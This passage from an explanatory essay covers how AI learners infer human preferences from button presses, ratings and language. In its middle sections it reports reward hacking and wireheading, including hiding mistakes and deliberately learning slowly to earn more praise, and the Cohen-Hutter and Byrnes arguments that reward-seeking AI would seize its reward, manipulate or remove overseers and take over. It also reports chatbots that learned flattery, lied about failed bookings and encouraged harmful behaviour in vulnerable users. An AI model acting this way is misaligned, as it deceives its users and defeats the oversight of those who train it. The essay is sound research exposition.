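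If the tests were always conclusive, q would be 0 or 1 for every patient. Every sensible doctor would then make the same decisions, and no algorithm could work out c from them. When some cases are uncertain, the level of risk at which a doctor starts treating reveals c. A doctor who treats patients with a 12% risk but not those with an 8% risk has a c of about 0.1, and so considers a missed heart attack about nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

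To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p measures how densely cases occur near the threshold. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and about 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do much better in general.

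The doctor in this model is always consistent. The uncertainty is about the patients' conditions, and the learner must know how likely a heart attack was in each case. The model also assumes that people minimise expected cost, which they may not do.

### Was it a wish or a mistake?

Suppose the teacher of the block robot presses for the first block of every session, whatever its colour, and after that only for red ones. The teacher may want the first block in the box regardless of its colour, or may want only red blocks but like to begin with some encouragement. Both explanations predict the same presses in every session, but the robot should put in a blue block that comes first only if the first explanation is right.

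Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's habits, biases and errors. The learner observes only the result:

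planner(reward function) = behaviour

Their theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function. Watching the person for longer can't help, since the theorem applies even when the learner can already predict everything the person will do.

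Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that this ambiguity can lead to large *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one, judged by the true reward function. Whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half the maximum possible regret.

A natural reply is that the learner should prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They find that absurd explanations do very well by this standard. Applied to the teacher's presses, they include:

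- The teacher wants nothing at all and just happens to press this way.
- The teacher wants to make exactly these presses, each for its own sake.
- The teacher hates making these presses and always does the worst thing available.

A program for any of these explanations needs a description of the teacher's behaviour and a few more lines. A sensible explanation can't be much shorter, because it must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and it is probably longer, because it must separate the teacher's wishes from the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it. They point out that biases have particular strengths. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people are willing to pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their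 minds.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't separate a wish from its opposite. Someone who sensibly pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the reverse and always chooses badly, and describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs. This resembles the reversed signal with two boxes, but a third box wouldn't help here because the planner can be anything. The argument applies only to programming languages that weren't designed to make the sensible explanation the shortest.

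The theorem does not rule out learners that make assumptions about people. Policy Shaping, for example, assumes that a press is right more than half the time, which excludes the perverse teacher. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

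Researchers have tried several such assumptions. Evans and colleagues assumed that people have particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the strength of those biases together with each person's preferences. Another approach starts with a near-rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's systematic mistakes.

Laidlaw and Russell consider a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible use of them. If the learner knows which measurements the doctor uses, it can still find c, and the formula for how many decisions it needs hardly changes. If it doesn't know, it can still find c under an extra technical condition, but it may need about four times as many decisions to halve its error, instead of twice as many. In either case, the learner has to know something about the form the doctor's errors take. Assuming only that the decisions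 are nearly optimal isn't enough to find c, even with unlimited data.

A designer can't establish these assumptions by watching behaviour, so they need support from elsewhere, such as people's agreement about one another's mistakes. Getting them wrong can be worse than staying unsure, because a learner with a mistaken model of people can become very confident of the wrong answer, and more data may only make it more so.

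### What did the teacher think happened?

A teacher's yes or no is a judgment of what they believe the learner did. In one of OpenAI's early experiments with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, and people watching on video approved because they thought the hand had grasped it. The customers who thanked an agent for a failure made the same kind of mistake.

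*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the teacher believed had happened. If the learner knows that the teacher said yes because they thought the hand was holding the ball, it can conclude that the teacher wants the hand to hold the ball.

In their model, the teacher cares about certain features of behaviour, each of which has a value. The true worth of a piece of behaviour is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The teacher's score is the same sum, but weighted by how strongly the teacher *believes* each feature is present. The learner knows both the true features and the believed ones, and must infer the values from the scores.

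Lang and Forré give an example about computer code, which can be simplified to two features. Suppose the teacher values a working program at 3 points and a security hole at −5.

| Program | True features | Features the teacher believes in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works, has a hole | Works | 3 |
| 2 | Works, has a hole | Works, has a hole | −2 |

With Program 1 alone, the learner can work out that a working program is worth 3 but learns nothing about holes. It might conclude that holes are good, since nothing in the feedback contradicts this. With Program 2 as well, it can work out that a hole is worth −5. It then knows that Program 1 is worth −2, even though the teacher missed the hole and gave the program 3.

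The ambiguity that remains in the model is

Amb = Λ(ker(ℰ) ∩ 𝒱)

ℰ maps feature values to the scores they would produce, so ker(ℰ) contains every change to the values that leaves all the scores the same. 𝒱 contains the values that the learner's prior knowledge allows. Λ maps a change in the values to its effect on the true worth of each possible piece of behaviour. With Program 1 alone, the learner can change the value of a hole without changing any score, but this affects what the program is really worth.

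The ambiguity disappears when no allowed change of this kind affects the true worth of anything. One way to guarantee this is for the true features of every possible behaviour to be a weighted sum of combinations the teacher has believed in. In practice, the teacher must at least sometimes notice any problem that can occur. Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. For example, a learner needs a child's opinions of four stories to find out how much the child values four features, but three stories are enough if the learner already knows that the child dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as they like scary stories.

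The main version of the model uses exact numerical scores, and a yes or no would give the learner much less information. A bigger practical problem is that nobody has a complete list of the features a teacher cares about, let alone a record of what the teacher believes about each one.

Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement for an exact model of the teacher's beliefs. A substitute model is good enough if it *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true worth and feedback that the true model allows. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, the learner can use it to recover the true worth of all behaviour without finding the exact model. But a substitute that covers the true model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. A more flexible substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but the feedback may then no longer be enough to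 determine the true worth of all behaviour.

They suggest building the substitute from a large AI model of the kind behind chatbots. The model's internal activity would serve as the list of features, because researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of that activity. A second version of the model would stand in for the teacher's beliefs. Designers might create it by instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier, less capable copy. They would then find the values that best explain the teacher's scores, using the second version's activity, and apply those values to the first version's activity to estimate true worth.

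The proposal is untested, and Lang and Forré call the imitation of the teacher's beliefs its most speculative part. Even if a model answers as a mistaken person would, it may still represent the truth internally. The second version would then represent the security hole that the teacher missed, and the method would treat the teacher's 3 points as if the teacher had known about the hole.

The learner can sometimes avoid guessing what the teacher believes by making its actions easier to see. Suppose a cleaning robot doesn't know whether its teacher wants a clean flat or just one that looks clean. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest it sweep dust under the rug while the teacher is watching, so that the teacher's feedback shows which one they want, whereas a robot that only tried to get as many yes answers as possible would wait until the teacher had left the room.

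### What an informed teacher would want

Since teachers can be wrong about what happened, Cederborg and Oudeyer define success by the teacher's *informed preferences*. A hypothetical informed version of the teacher knows every fact and understands every concept that the teacher would consider relevant to the learner's choice. The right action is the one this version would think best for the real, uninformed teacher. For example, dust under the rug is relevant if the teacher wants a clean flat, but perhaps not if the teacher only wants the flat to look tidy for guests.

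In one of their examples, Steve buys an expensive security robot because he expects Bill to break into his building and wants him on video. A masked burglar arrives, clearly much taller than Bill. The robot hides and raises the alarm. Steve, watching from home, gives the robot strong negative feedback and orders it forward to film Bill's face. The robot has reason to think that the burglar would steal it and that the video would be useless. If an informed Steve would want the robot to stay hidden, then staying hidden is the right action, despite his order and feedback.

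The definition uses the phrase "best for the real teacher" because knowledge changes what people need. Suppose Steve will never find out that the burglar wasn't Bill unless the robot moves. An informed Steve would already know this, so he would care only about saving the robot, but the real Steve might consider the information worth the risk.

Nobody can check for certain whether a robot has met this standard, because the list of facts that might change Steve's mind has no clear end. Cederborg and Oudeyer include the effects of overcrowded prisons and his own reasons for wanting revenge. The definition may also give more than one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, so what an informed Steve wanted might depend on the order in which he learned the facts.

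Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that no sensor or formula can give the learner its true score. They argue that a measurable standard does not remove the difficulty, because someone still has to judge whether it is the right standard. For example, a robot told to minimise dust could get a perfect score by burning the building down. Under their definition, the learner can only do what seems best given its evidence and its assumptions about people, and those assumptions may be wrong.

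## Will the learner pursue the task or the press?

A learner trained on button presses may come to pursue the presses instead of the task, especially if it plans ahead and can get presses without doing the task. Its behaviour during training may not show which it is pursuing, because a learner with either goal would act the same as long as doing the task is the only way to get a press.

Suppose the teacher of the block robot has been pressing whenever a red block goes into the box, and one day leaves the button on the table, within reach. A robot that wants red blocks in the box goes on collecting them, but a robot that wants presses puts a heavy block on the button. (A robot "wants" an outcome here if it picks whichever actions it expects to bring that outcome about.)

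The learner had to deal with the earlier ambiguities, which were about the teacher, but the designer has to deal with this one because it is about the learner.

### More praise for less work

A learner can go wrong without touching the button. Cederborg describes several ways a learner can get a higher feedback total from a teacher who responds normally.

The learner can get more presses by learning slowly. Suppose the teacher presses for every correct block and leaves once the robot has sorted 20 in a row. A robot that learns at once gets 20 presses, while one that deliberately makes a mistake after every 19 correct blocks gets 19 presses a round indefinitely. If each press earns a point and each mistake loses one, it still gains 18 points a round.

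The robot can also hide a mistake. If it has put a blue cube in the box and expects to lose a point when the teacher notices, it can cover the cube with a red ball. It then avoids the loss and earns a press for the ball.

The robot can also earn presses by making a mess and cleaning it up. It tips eight red blocks out of the box while the teacher is away, then earns eight presses for putting them back. Even if the teacher is watching, the robot comes out ahead as long as the scolding takes away fewer than eight points. Most of the people who trained virtual dogs for Ho and colleagues gave feedback that would have let the dog gain from a similar trick.

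Cederborg also considers teachers who criticise more than they praise. A learner that tries to maximise its total score could be so unpleasant to work with that the teacher gives up, since no feedback is better than a negative total. A learner that treats each "no" as a judgement of its action would have reason to keep such a teacher, because every "no" rules something out.

A learner could discover some of these tricks by trial and error. Making a mess soon brings presses, and a mistake that happens to end up under another block brings fewer scoldings. Learning slowly is a harder trick to discover, because it benefits the learner only once the teacher would otherwise have gone home.

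*Reward hacking* means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats *wireheading* as a special case in which the learner tampers with how its reward is measured. A robot that refills a box it has emptied is doing ordinary reward hacking, because the teacher still decides when to press the button, while a robot that puts a block on the button is wireheading. A better-designed reward may prevent the ordinary kind, but preventing wireheading requires a learner that cannot control its own reward signal.

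### Would an advanced learner test the button?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable learner would find out whether it can get reward without doing the task, and then take control of the reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows the number to the learner, which acts to maximize its reward.

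So far, the learner's reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Unless it starts out strongly favoring one explanation of the reward, the learner should treat both as plausible. It can test them by putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes to 1 while the box shows something lower, the box explanation is wrong, and from then on the learner will try to maximize only the number the camera sees.

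The block robot could run the same test by pressing its own button. Suppose it currently gets a press on 60% of its turns and assigns a 10% chance to a press counting no matter who or what makes it. Putting a block on the button takes one turn, so the robot loses about half a press on average. If the block's press counts, the robot gets a press on every later turn, a gain of 0.4 per turn. With 1,000 turns left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 presses, far more than the robot loses by testing. With ten turns left, the expected gain is 0.4 presses, which is less than the loss.

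Cohen and Hutter expect that once such a learner controls its reward, it will protect that control. It could always use more energy to slightly reduce the chance that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person would damage the camera. If it could outcompete humanity for that energy, people would have none left to live on.

The argument is about learners that plan over the long term in an environment they don't fully know. It makes six assumptions:

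- The learner is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, and understands what it can gain by learning more.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- It can test the explanations against each other at little cost.
- If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, a learner with enough possible actions can probably do it.
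- A sufficiently advanced learner can beat less capable opponents, including people, wherever winning is possible.

Designers could make some of these assumptions false. A program that has only encountered chess positions may strongly favor the explanation that reward comes from winning, because one involving computers and memory cells would be far more complicated. For a learner that optimizes only for the next few minutes, the test may not be worth running, as with the robot that had ten turns left. Physical barriers could put the reward out of reach.

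The first assumption contains the most disputed step, that the learner will try to work out what produces its reward and then act on the answer. A program written to choose whichever plan has the highest predicted reward does this, but a neural network that has merely been shaped by reward may not.

### An AI addicted to a button

Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) considers deliberately making an AI want its reward button pressed. He has in mind a future system that works the way he thinks the human brain does. It has a model of the world and a *value function*, which is a learned estimate of how good each situation is. It chooses plans that lead to situations it rates highly.

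Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. People don't become addicted by hearing that a drug exists, so the designers would have to give the AI a few "hits". They would also let it watch on video as someone pressed the button. Because the press would be striking and always come immediately before the reward, the value function would quickly learn to rate it highly. Before starting, he would switch off or weaken competing drives, such as curiosity, and wait until the AI understood the world fairly well.

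He doesn't think this would take millions of repetitions. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can work out how to book another table and which bus to take there. An AI that planned equally well could pursue another press after only a few.

The designers could then offer to press the button in return for work. In one of Byrnes's examples, the AI gets $100,000 and a promise that its owner will press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner withdraws the money but waits a year before pressing, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other tricks. The owner needs no special skill at supervising an AI, but must have kept such promises before so that the AI trusts this one.

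The designers could even ask the AI for a better way to make AI safe, and have a second copy argue against its proposal. They would press the button for whichever copy was more convincing.

Yet Byrnes calls the whole plan terrible. He argues that the AI would care about the button press and not about the people pressing. It would manipulate them or seize the button once it could, and it would probably want to get rid of anyone who might interfere. The two copies would not reliably check each other, because both would gain from taking over the buttons. Even if the AI never escaped, people might press the button for a safety proposal that sounded convincing but didn't work.

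Better security would only delay the problem. Byrnes discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of rewarding an AI with secret number sequences that it can't produce itself and that its operators can destroy if it rebels. Byrnes considers this only slightly better than a button on a wall, but he analyses it because he expects people to be tempted by it.

Commenters on the essay doubted that the AI would keep wanting the press. One pointed out that addicts often wish they could stop craving the drug, or look for a better one, so a more intelligent AI might remove the craving or develop it into something strange. Byrnes answers that people want to quit because they have other desires, which the designers would have switched off in the AI. He adds that an AI that kept learning would find other red buttons disappointing. He concedes that it might build its own button and connect it to its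 reward, and he relies on computer security to prevent this for a while.

Another commenter asked whether the AI would come to value the things that usually lead to presses, such as knowledge and resources, and keep those values when it reflected on what it wanted. A third thought reward-seeking AIs might be safer than the alternatives for a time, because they might be less likely to scheme for a distant goal. That commenter imagined an AI that cared only about its reward in the current episode and so would have less reason to take over the reward process.

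### Could reward shape a learner without becoming its goal?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a common kind of learner will probably not make reward its main goal. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because in training it strengthens whatever produced the preceding behaviour.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. The network doesn't have to be processing anything about reward for this to happen. We don't usually expect a robot trained in a room with blue walls to end up wanting blue walls, and Turner sees no more reason to expect it to want reward.

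Later, the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and weaken its interest in rubbish. A robot that wants the rubbish put away can foresee this and leave the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason, since they can see that addiction would turn them against what they now care about.

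Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their overriding goal. Turner uses this example to answer the common objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce learners that want reward. Selection for reward also selects for everything that accompanied reward in training, including putting rubbish away.

Defenders of the camera argument can answer that some tasks require a learner to work out where reward comes from. A learner that gets only 50 attempts at an unfamiliar video game, for example, can't do well unless it investigates what raises the score. This is a good reason to expect capable learners to reason about reward, but such a learner might still prefer winning the game to altering the scoreboard.

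Turner acknowledges several limits to the argument. In 2023 Turner added a note to the essay that the argument is about *model-free policy-gradient* methods, in which reward directly adjusts a learner's tendencies to act and the learner doesn't plan with a separate model of the world. If a learner presses the button by accident early on, training will strengthen its tendency to press it, so Turner recommends keeping the button away until the learner can foresee the effects of pressing it. Turner also quotes Quintin Pope's suggestion that even then, an AI might seize the button to stop people from changing its goals.

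Byrnes thinks he and Turner are both right, because Turner denies that every AI will want the button, while Byrnes claims that designers could produce one that does. Byrnes also describes a way to keep an AI from wanting the button, in which people pause the AI, score its work and deliver the reward without letting it see them. The AI would then find sending a good email satisfying in itself. But he expects an AI trained this way to learn to value *seeming* to do well and to avoid getting caught.

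So whether a learner comes to pursue the press depends on facts about how designers built and trained it.

| | Press more likely to become the goal | Task more likely to become the goal |
|---|---|---|
| How it chooses actions | Picks the plan with the highest predicted reward | Follows tendencies that reward strengthened |
| What it perceives just before reward | The teacher pressing the button | Its own finished work |
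| What it knows when training starts | That presses produce reward | Nothing about reward |
| Other ways to get reward during training | Easy to find | None |
| How far ahead it plans | Years | Minutes |

The answer depends mostly on how the learner chooses its actions. If its program picks plans by predicted reward, Turner's argument doesn't apply. Otherwise, its experience in training will probably determine whether it pursues the task or the press. Language models are a difficult case because they learn about reward from text before anyone rewards them, and Turner says in his essay that he had not yet analysed the effect of this.

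*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested learners trained with PPO, one of the algorithms Turner had in mind. The learners had a signal that worked like a bodily need, which they could satisfy themselves. In both tasks, they ended their attempts with the need satisfied and the task unsolved, even though solving it would have been the best policy. They did worse than learners with no such signal, but a modest penalty for resetting the signal got them to do the task again. The result fits Turner's warning about early access, because these learners could satisfy the need throughout training. It is weaker evidence about learners that discover a button only after they have learned to pursue something else.

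### What chatbots learned from approval

Chatbots can learn to say things that make users press the thumbs-up button, even though they usually can't press it themselves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later the company began to withdraw it.

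OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This early assessment didn't measure how much the ratings contributed on their own.

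The checks before release missed the problem partly because they also relied on users' approval. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, tracking measures such as thumbs up and thumbs down, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and trusted the users' reactions. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

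Simulations had already produced more extreme behaviour. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model with KTO on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if there had been no error, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

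In another setting, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging the behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model because they didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful responses.

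Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Larger models of another family also learned harmful behaviour. The experiments show what a chatbot can learn from users like these, but not how many real users would reward it this way.

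In Meta's experiment with real users, Han and colleagues trained versions of a chatbot to earn hearts as well as high scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts. The version with the strongest incentive to earn hearts received 28% more than one with no such incentive (about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000), but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot wished them well and said goodbye each time. It also ended its replies with a follow-up question about half as often. A weaker incentive produced 9.7% more hearts and a 4% fall in helpfulness,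 without the repeated goodbyes. The researchers suggest rewarding a reply for its expected hearts only if it is also helpful.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with models that predict users' reactions. Users seldom gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs preferred long answers over clarifying questions. Thumbs up also clustered at the ends of conversations, among the thanks and good wishes. Some kinds of conversation earned far more approval than others, so a model could predict approval by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer. The developers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

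These chatbots gained approval at the expense of the task, but approval may not have been their goal. Meta's chatbot could have learned to say "bye" just because hearts had followed goodbyes, much as Turner's robot learned to pick up rubbish. The difference would matter if the chatbot found a new way to get hearts, because a chatbot that only had a habit of saying goodbye would have no reason to use it.

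### If a press is only evidence

Suppose the block robot assigns a 30% probability to the teacher wanting blue cubes. In its model, putting a blue cube in the box leads to a press 90% of the time if the teacher wants them and 10% of the time if not. The robot puts one in the box and the teacher presses, which raises the probability that the teacher wants blue cubes to 79%.

Suppose the robot puts a block on the button instead. The button goes down whatever the teacher wants, so the likelihood of a press is 1 under both hypotheses and the probability stays at 30%. A robot that wants to do what the teacher wants therefore gains nothing by pressing its own button. Cederborg's other tricks don't help it either, because covering a blue cube doesn't make it one the teacher wants, and learning slowly only delays the task.

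This protection depends on how the robot interprets presses. If it applied the figures 0.9 and 0.1 to every press, two presses of its own would make it 97% sure that the teacher wanted blue cubes. It would have tampered with its evidence instead of its reward, and would then fill the box with blue cubes, believing the teacher wanted them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns of a related problem when people's feedback trains a reward function, since a learner that influences the feedback also influences what it will later count as good.

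*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a learner that uses rewards to find out what is valuable, but may take an action only if the reward it expects to receive matches the reward it would expect if rewards reflected value correctly. If the block robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the teacher wants blue cubes, it should expect honest feedback to bring a press about 30% of the time. If it also knows that a block on the button will certainly produce a press, the two expected rewards differ and the rule forbids the action. The designer doesn't have to list every way of tampering with the button, but the robot's predictions have to be good enough to reveal the mismatch.

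A learner that treats rewards as evidence can also change its mind without receiving a reward. Slides by de Font Reaulx (2026) give the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. In standard reinforcement learning, the learner both learns from reward and aims for it. On de Font Reaulx's account, the learner aims for a hidden value and uses reward only as evidence of what that value is.

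Flattery remains a problem because the presses it produces are sincere. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 6% of good answers and 2% of bad ones, and flattery triples both rates. Flattered bad answers then get a thumbs up 6% of the time, the same as good answers without flattery. A learner with an accurate model of flattery's effect can correct for it, but one without such a model will rate the flattered bad answers as good. The learner also needs to model the effects of teachers' mistakes about what happened, and of every other influence on a press.

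A learner might also change what the teacher wants. If it aims to satisfy whatever wishes the teacher ends up with, it could persuade the teacher to want something easy to provide. The designer has to decide whether the wishes that count are those the teacher had before the conversation or after it. Ruling out all influence would also rule out useful advice.

The hardest part may be building such a learner. A designer can program Bayes' rule into the block robot. With a large neural network, the designer could use the presses to estimate what users want and train the network to score well on that estimate. But that would make the estimate the reward, and the network could learn to exploit the estimate's errors, just as Meta's chatbot exploited the link between goodbyes and hearts.

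## What do words add?

With words, a person can tell a learner which part of an action mattered, whereas a yes-or-no press applies to the action as a whole. The person can also describe things the learner hasn't tried yet. But people leave a lot unsaid and often don't mean exactly what they say, so a learner has to interpret words just as it has to interpret presses.

Suppose the block robot picks up a large red ball and the teacher, instead of pressing the button, says "Good, it's red." "Good" has the same effect as a press and cuts the robot's 27 possible rules to eight. "It's red" then rules out the four in which colour doesn't matter. The teacher may still want any red block, any red ball, any large red block or only large red balls.

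If the teacher means that only the colour matters, one rule remains, and the robot has learned from one remark what took four trials with the button. "Good" gives 1.75 bits, "it's red" gives one more, and the other two come from what the teacher didn't mention.

How much the robot can infer from an omission depends on how it assumes the teacher chooses what to mention. Suppose the teacher always names one required feature, chosen at random. A teacher who wants any red block will always mention the colour, one who wants red balls will mention it half the time, and one who wants large red balls will mention it a third of the time. When the teacher mentions only the colour, Bayes' rule gives "any red block" a probability of 43%, compared with 25% if the robot ignores the omission. The probability reaches 100% only if the teacher always names every required feature.

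### From a comment to a reward function

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a learner that accepts whatever a teacher chooses to write. It extracts two things from each comment. The sentiment, ζ (zeta), is a number for how positive or negative the comment is. The target, f, lists the features the comment is about, and the learner finds it differently for each kind of comment:

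- Praise or criticism, such as "Good job", is about everything the learner just did, so f contains the features of that behaviour.
- A comment like "Top left would have been better" is about an action the learner could have taken, so f contains the features of that action.
- A description, such as "I think Yellow is bad", names the features itself.

The model assumes that the sentiment reflects how much the teacher values those features, plus some random noise:

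ζ = f · w + noise

Here w contains a weight for each feature, the number of points that feature is worth to the teacher. The product f · w is the sum of each feature's entry in f times its weight. Linear regression finds the weights that best fit many equations of this kind. In the Bayesian version, the learner starts with a prior for every weight and updates it after each comment. For each prior, Sumers and colleagues used a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5.

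Suppose the block robot uses their settings, picks up a large red ball and gets a comment with a sentiment of +10. If the comment is "Good job", f gives a third each to red, ball and large. The estimates for all three weights rise from 0 to 9.4, but each estimate remains very uncertain, because its standard deviation only falls from 5 to 4.1. If the comment is "Red is good", only the estimate for red rises, to 9.8, and its standard deviation falls to 0.7.

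To find out how people teach, the researchers had 104 pairs play a game. One player, the learner, steered a robot for eight seconds at a time, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and write anything after each of the ten rounds. Teachers praised or criticised in 63% of rounds, described the shapes in 34% and named a better action in 6%. They tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

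Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The "literal" program used the model described above. The "pragmatic" program added two assumptions about how people talk. It treated a feature mentioned without sentiment, as in "pink circles", as a recommendation, and it lowered the weight of any feature the teacher left out. The third program was a small neural network trained on the games between people.

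| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The human learners had an advantage because they also saw their score after each round. In a separate test using only descriptions from the original games, the pragmatic program scored 58% and the literal one 41%, so teachers implied much of the useful information. Given only praise and criticism, the pragmatic program scored 50%.

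The game was simple enough that the researchers could list nearly all the words people would use for its three colours, three shapes and four corners, which nobody could do for a household. Lowering the weight of unmentioned features also suited the game, because one combination of colour and shape marked the most valuable objects.

### Asking people for their reasons

People can also explain their choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, and which features decided their choice. The learner treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant, and uses that assumption to create more data.

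Suppose the teacher prefers a large red ball to a small blue cube "because it's red". If shape and size are irrelevant, the teacher should also prefer a large red cube to a small blue ball, a small red ball to a large blue cube, and a small red cube to a large blue ball, so one answer becomes four. The mushrooms had six features, so if only one mattered and the two mushrooms differed in all six, one answer would become 32.

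In simulations, the full method needed fewer examples to learn an accurate reward function than a method that used comparisons alone. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. The full method also did better with real descriptions of what people wanted from a flight, which GPT-4 converted into lists of features. Some of the descriptions were untidy, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops".

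Peng and colleagues confirmed the advantage with 36 people in three groups of 12. People who described their reasons didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only chose between mushrooms, though a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. A bigger limitation is that the researchers gave participants the reward function and taught them to use it, so everyone knew the right reasons. Somebody choosing a real dinner may not know why they prefer it, and an incomplete reason could mislead the learner. If the teacher above also cared about size, the invented comparison between a small red cube and a large blue ball could be wrong, and the learner would train on it as though the teacher had made it.

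The learner can also suggest reasons for a person's choice and let the person correct them. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, and probably doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use this example in *From Weights to Words* to show how much people know about which differences could matter. A standard preference model lacks this knowledge and treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason.

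The method gets the missing knowledge from a language model, which lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. It groups the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. The method matches each dimension to a pattern in the 4,096 numbers that represent an option inside a second model. After someone chooses, the program can show what it has inferred about the three dimensions on which the options differed most, and the person can correct it.

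The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each of whom made 20 choices. Limiting the preference model to the ten named dimensions, rather than to ten random patterns, improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The gain came from a better prior and required no extra work from participants.

| What people could do with each inference | Further gain, dilemmas | Further gain, films |
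|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove it | 4.5 points | None (−0.7) |
| Change it on a five-step scale | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when people had made only a few choices, which revealed little on their own. But people who kept or removed inferences about their taste in films clearly preferred the resulting summary to one made without their corrections, even though the corrections hadn't improved the predictions. Someone's agreement with a description of their preferences therefore doesn't show that it predicts their choices any better.

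### What the speaker could have said

The block robot drew two bits of information from what its teacher left out. John Wentworth's essay *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* formalizes this kind of inference. A *communication prior* is the assumption that people choose their words in order to be understood.

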